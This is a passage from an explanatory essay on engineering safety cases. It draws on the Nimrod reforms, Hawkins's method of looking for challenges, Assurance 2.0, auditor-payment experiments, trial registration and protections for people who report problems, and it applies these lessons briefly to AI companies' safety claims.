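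The ministry accepted 62 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle, and rejected four, including the new name (Ministry of Defence, 2016). It thought that changing the name would cause confusion and wasn't needed to achieve his purpose. Haddon-Cave welcomed the overall response, including the ministry's new approach to safety cases.

The definition probably mattered more than the name. The ministry's old standard described a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe". For military aircraft, the ministry replaced this with Haddon-Cave's definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The new definition claims less about what a document can prove, and it doesn't require authors to start from the conclusion that the system is safe. But it is no more precise, because it sets no limit and "reasonable confirmation"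 also has to be interpreted.

There is little evidence on whether the reforms worked. In *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, its 2012 audit of the Military Aviation Authority, the MAA External Audit Panel found that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft were increasingly involved in safety cases, though this was "still an evolving area". The panel didn't examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent, and it thought the ministry might need to make clearer who owned them at each stage.

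Hawkins has since proposed a more practical way to reverse the argument. After writing each layer, engineers must look for ways it could be wrong. They can answer a challenge by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, justifying confidence in doubtful evidence, relying on users' precautions, or monitoring the system in use. Independent reviewers then look for challenges the engineers missed.

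Hawkins's example is an insulin pump. The engineers start with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When they look for challenges, they find that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, so they add a fourth hazard and a claim that they have controlled it. They also consider whether users might modify the pump, but dismiss this because tests show that it is tamper-proof. Hawkins wants them to keep a record of both challenges even after answering them.

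Such a record helps with the last question in the five-part test, because it lists findings that would undermine the claim. But the top-level claim is still that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the engineers define "adequately safe" as having reduced every hazard to ALARP, so a company could follow the whole method without setting a numerical limit. The engineers also choose their own challenges, and Hawkins advises them to focus on the significant ones. This keeps the work manageable, but a team with a launch date could raise only the challenges it knows how to answer.

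Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stronger check in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want authors to record doubts that could defeat a claim and to consider a counter-case arguing that the claim is false. They also judge evidence by how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite. By that standard, passing a review that nearly every system passes, safe or unsafe, is very weak evidence. A counter-case could also expose a vague claim, because nobody can argue that a system is not "acceptably safe" without deciding what would be unacceptable.

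### Making candour less risky

These methods depend on engineers being willing to write down what they find and reviewers being willing to disagree with the company, and it seems to matter who pays the reviewers.

The best evidence on how it matters who pays auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

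The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid. A second auditor can recheck a chimney's emissions far more easily than a judgement that a risk is tolerable. Still, the AI companies hiring auditors under the White House accord will have an arrangement similar to the one that failed in Gujarat.

Fixing the criteria before testing also removes the temptation to pick a favorable test afterward. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the company has to name in advance the one test that counts, the system has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can run all five and then choose, the chance that the system passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

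Medicine offers some evidence that advance commitments matter. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only 2 did. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Mowshowitz sought a similar commitment when he asked what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's biology threshold.

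Publication would let outsiders check whether a company had kept to its criteria, and it might also improve the skills of people who work with safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews in which such people complained that secrecy left them few real examples to learn from. But publication discourages vagueness only if readers are sceptical, and the laboratory experiments on disclosure suggest that many aren't.

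Publication also exposes anyone who admits a problem to legal risk, so it may need to come with protection. For example, since 1976, American pilots and others in aviation have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes don't qualify.

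The British military tried something similar after the Nimrod inquiry. Engineers responsible for airworthiness can now go straight to the regulator, bypassing their superiors, and the ministry has promoted a "just culture", in which people should be able to report honest mistakes without fear of blame. The MAA External Audit Panel found this direct access in place in 2012. Such protections encourage people to report problems, but the regulator's staff had not been able to make full use of the incident reports they received because they had other priorities.

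These schemes mainly protect individuals who report events. A company that publishes an honest estimate of risk has less protection, though California's good-faith exception for AI developers may help. In American courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, partly because allowing this would discourage owners from making repairs. Lawmakers could treat honest risk estimates the same way, but victims might lose their best evidence, and companies would have a reason to label every damaging memo a risk estimate.

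### The case against numbers

Readers may trust a number more than a verbal claim, even when less evidence supports the number. The Nimrod's safety case gave an exact rate for fuel leaks that was far too low. Saying only that leaks were possible would have been vaguer but more accurate.

An exact target also lets engineers adjust their calculations to meet it. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of ten figures, and an engineer lowers each one by 20%. No single change looks dishonest, but 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11, so the estimated risk falls by a factor of roughly nine. That is enough to bring an estimate of 9 in a billion down to a target of 1 in a billion. The engineer may not notice the bias, since each figure was uncertain anyway. The FAA asks manufacturers to justify their assumptions, but that guards against this only if a reviewer has time to check all ten. The readings just below the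 limit in Gujarat are an example of what can happen when nobody checks.

Companies that are candid enough to publish a precise figure can also put themselves at a disadvantage, because critics can quote a figure more easily than the word "low". Requiring every developer to use the same scale would remove most of that disadvantage.

These objections are stronger against bare numbers than against precision in general. A company can state exactly what it has tested and say where it is relying on judgement. Suppose a railway writes that its control system has run for 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the test conditions match real use, a reader can work out with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 33,000 hours, and decide whether that is good enough. A reader can't do this if the railway only calls the system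 "acceptably safe" or gives a figure of one in a billion that nobody has tested.

### Do safety cases work at all?

All these remedies assume that a better safety case makes a system safer, but there is little evidence for that. Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people to take part in their study and interviewed the nine who agreed. These nine found safety cases useful, especially for explaining a safety argument to others. An assessor at a US federal agency said safety cases helped regulators to be "less ambiguous" about problems with a product. Some worried that the method was so flexible that manufacturers could overlook or omit dangers. The study records the impressions of nine volunteers who already work in the field, so it can't show whether safety cases reduce accidents.

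Habli and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. Few safety cases are public, companies often can't share their data, and the outcomes that matter most are extremely rare. No company is likely to pay for two complete justifications of the same system just so researchers can compare them. They also argue that a useless safety case does harm, because it takes money away from other safety work.

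They sketch a study that might help. The study would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case, a log showing that every hazard is low or tolerable, and the documents required by the industry's software standard. It would test whether engineers understood the software's possible failures better, then count the safety events the software caused over five years. One plausible result is that a clearer argument would make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software but would prevent some incidents with a system that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They admit that the study would be expensive, and expect that observing real projects will usually be more practical than running experiments.

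Habli and colleagues also want researchers to distinguish between testing a method in a real company and merely illustrating it. An illustration, they write, "has explanatory value, but no external validity". Hawkins was one of the three authors, and his own insulin pump example is an illustration by that standard. He acknowledges this by leaving trials on more complex systems, and by independent developers, to future work. The three researchers warn that companies could make their practice worse by adopting new methods before such trials.
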